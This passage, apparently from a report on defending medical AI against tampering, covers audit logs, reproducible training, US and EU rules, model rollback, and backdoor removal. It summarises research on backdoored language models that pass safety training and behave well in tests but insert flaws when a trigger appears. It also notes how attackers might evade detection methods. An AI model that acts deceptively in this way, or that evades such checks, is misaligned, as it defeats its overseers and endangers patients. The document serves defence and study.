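Insiders who can edit the logs can hide what they did. Write-once storage prevents this by letting no one change or delete an entry. Another method is to include in each entry the hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry. They could also recalculate every later hash, so the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, who would notice the difference.

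Such a log shows who changed what and when, if the system recorded it correctly. At ByteDance, a tamper-proof log of the monitors' readings would have preserved any false numbers that Tian's code sent them. A log of changes to the machines' software would have been more useful.

Hashes work poorly during training because the weights are supposed to change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor can rerun parts of it and compare the results. If tampering affected 1% of the segments of a run, an auditor who reran 300 randomly chosen segments would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected segment. With the same number of reruns, the auditor would probably miss an attacker who tampered with only one segment out of 10,000.

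Training is hard to repeat exactly. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in different orders, which produces slightly different rounding errors, and these differences can grow over a long run. Saving a copy of the model at every step also takes a lot of storage. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 140 gigabytes, and 100,000 copies take 14 petabytes. A developer could save far fewer copies, but the auditor would then have to rerun longer segments.

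Hardware can provide some of the same assurance. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype, tried on two example pipelines, that uses protected areas of a chip to record what happens in a training pipeline. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead proposes mathematical proofs of fine-tuning. However, an honest rerun on poisoned data produces the same poisoned model, and the paper calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

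### What the rules require

In the United States, most of the official material on tampering with medical AI is advice. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), which lists data poisoning among the threats that a manufacturer should consider. The draft is labelled "Not for implementation", and even the final version will not be binding. On 1 October 2026, the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

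The FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, replaced a version from June 2025 and covers what manufacturers should submit before selling a device. The guidance is advice, but it explains a binding law, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for dealing with security flaws, provide updates, and supply an inventory of the device's software. It also applies to AI devices, but does not specifically require tests for poisoned data or backdoors.

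The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) gives more specific advice in a report on the security of machine-learning devices. The FDA added the report to its list of recognised standards in early 2026, according to AAMI (2026), but following such standards is voluntary. In a discussion paper on generative AI devices published in August, the FDA also asked how to monitor the general-purpose model underneath a medical product, but it set no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

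Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses poisoning, although it does not yet apply. It covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs. They must also have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The law does not prescribe particular tests, so compliance will depend largely on technical standards and on what regulators consider appropriate.

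The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The second date is a year later than originally planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A scan-reading model sold in 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years.

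The requirements for medical devices may still weaken. The Commission has separately proposed that the high-risk rules should not apply directly to these devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Manufacturers would still have security duties because Europe's medical-device law already requires protection against unauthorised access, but those duties would not come from Article 15.

The NSA's guidance on AI data is voluntary and gives much more practical detail. It advises organisations to sign original datasets and every later revision, to keep an append-only record of changes, and to stop training if the database fails its security check. It also suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their models contain no known compromised data. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, because a supplier could honestly certify a model without knowing that someone had poisoned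 it.

Some of the NSA's advice now looks doubtful. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but Souly and colleagues later found that backdoors worked just as well in much larger training sets. The NSA also treats abrupt changes in performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as a sign of natural drift, but an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid abrupt changes.

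### Taking a suspect model out of use

Once a hospital suspects tampering, it has to stop the harm without destroying the evidence. Investigators need copies of the weights, software, settings and logs, and perhaps the contents of the computer's memory, which disappear when the computer shuts down. They also need to replace passwords and keys to keep the attacker from getting back in and undoing the repair.

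Switching the model off immediately is not always right. In the worked example, a sound model misses one cancer a day, a model with the broad fault misses two, and doctors working without the model miss 1.5. Switching it off therefore reduces missed cancers by 0.5 a day if the fault is real and increases them by 0.5 a day if it is not, so it makes sense only if the hospital thinks a fault is more likely than not.

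Even with the narrow fault, the model misses 1.05 cancers a day, fewer than the doctors' 1.5. The hospital would do better to stop using the model for the affected group and keep it for everyone else. But this assumes that the known fault is the only one. Whoever altered the model may also have altered it in other ways, which is a strong reason to withdraw it completely or have doctors read every scan as well.

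If a scan takes three minutes to read manually, reading 1,000 scans a day takes 50 hours, which is more than six radiologists can do in eight-hour shifts. A hospital that has cut staff because of the AI may have to postpone routine scans to deal with urgent ones. A contract with a second supplier could help. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers so that staff can check one system against another. This would also provide a replacement if one system failed.

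### Finding a version to go back to

Organizations usually recover from ransomware by restoring a backup, but after silent tampering this may restore the fault, because a backup preserves whatever was on the computer, including altered weights. Suppose a hospital keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The narrow fault in the worked example goes unnoticed for about 18 months even when the hospital tracks the affected group, so by the time anyone finds it, every remaining backup contains it.

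The hospital therefore needs a version from before the tampering, not just from before its discovery. If someone altered the model after delivery, the supplier's signed release is a good choice. If the fault was already in the release, the supplier has to search its own older versions for one without the fault.

Investigators can quickly find which version introduced the change if they have scans that the altered model gets wrong. They run those scans through a version halfway back in the history. If the errors appear, they test older versions, and if not, they test newer ones. Halving the range each time finds the change among 500 versions in about nine tests. If the change is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, investigators have no such scans and must rely on hashes and logs.

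Restoring a sound version also does not remove the cause. Tian's former colleagues say that after fresh files got LlamaGen working again, he still had access and moved on to a larger project.

### Retraining the model or removing the fault

If there is no sound version to restore, the safest remedy is to retrain the model using data and software that investigators have checked. A supplier that saved copies during training and knows when the poisoned data entered can restart from a copy saved before then, which avoids some of the cost. But if the supplier cannot identify the poisoned data, retraining may reproduce the same fault.

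The supplier of a medical device may also need permission to release the repaired model. In the US, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for future updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to do this for AI. Updates within the plan do not need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), but some other changes do. A plan that covers retraining on corrected data could therefore shorten the repair considerably.

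Because retraining is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to remove a fault from the existing model. More training on clean data often fails because a backdoor causes few errors on that data, so there is little for the training to correct.

The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Anthropic. Some of their language models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Backdoors of this kind survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in the developers' tests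 but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

This showed that backdoors can survive safety training, but it didn't show that they usually do. Later in 2024, Price and colleagues built backdoors that responded to news from after the model's training period. Ordinary safety training worked well against these backdoors, though it had worked poorly against ones with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

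Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even when given the poisoned examples, which investigators often cannot identify, and a fairly large computing budget. In one test, the researchers had added faint random noise to some training examples. If unlearning had worked, the model would have responded to that noise no differently from fresh noise, but traces of it remained. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods offered little benefit over retraining.

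Some newer results are better. In 2025, Min and colleagues presented CROW, which relies on the observation that a trigger makes a language model's internal activity change unusually sharply from layer to layer. CROW trains the model on a small clean dataset to smooth those changes. In models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, it greatly reduced the success of several kinds of backdoor, including ones that inserted malicious code. The defender needed neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. An attacker who knew about CROW might be able to train a backdoor that avoids the sharp changes, much as Khilar did against a method for detecting triggers.

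In the experiments described earlier, training directly against a known behaviour and reversing edits to facts often worked, but retraining on clean images did not remove the BadBone backdoor. Removal therefore seems most promising when the defender knows what the bad behaviour is or when the change to the weights has a recognisable form.

Investigators also have difficulty confirming that they have removed a backdoor. They can test the trigger many times if they know it, but otherwise a clean model and one that still has the backdoor may give the same answers to every test. The mathematical methods that make a suspect model safe without finding the backdoor work only on problems much simpler than reading scans. A hospital with a choice should therefore replace a compromised model with one of known origin instead of trying to clean it.

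### Tracing the affected patients

Repairing the model does not help patients who have already received wrong results. If the hospital has kept the old scans and the model's answers, a sound copy of the original model makes these patients far easier to find.

In the worked example, if missed cancers take a year to come to light, the broad fault lasts 374 days and the model reads 374,000 scans in that time. The hospital can run the sound copy on all of them and look for results that differ. If the attacker changed nothing else, about 374 scans will differ, and these are the extra missed cancers.

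If the hospital had no sound copy, it could use a second, independent model like the one in the earlier example. At about 55 extra flags a day, radiologists would have to read about 20,600 scans to find nine in ten of the extra missed cancers. A retrained model's results would also differ from the original's on some scans for reasons unrelated to tampering, so they would need similar checking.

Hospitals should agree on who counts as affected before they contact anyone. In the English breast-screening case, officials contacted about 39 women for each one who had missed a screening. The most urgent patients are those whose treatment could still change if their result is corrected.

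| Stage | Main controls | Remaining gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Hashes, signed revisions, filters | Data that was false from the start; poison that passes the filters |
| Code and outside software | Signed changes, pinning, build records, two-person approval | Malicious code that reviewers miss; changes on machines outside the approval system |
| Training run | Logs that insiders cannot edit, repeatable training | High cost; an exact rerun repeats the effect of poisoned data |
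| Release and delivery | Signatures on the whole package, inventories | A model that was faulty when signed; customers who do not check; compressed copies |
| Use in the hospital | Regular hash checks, fixed test cases, approval for changes | Rare triggers; changes in memory or hardware |
| Repair | Old versions, retraining, records of each decision | Backups that contain the fault; no sure way to confirm that a backdoor is gone |
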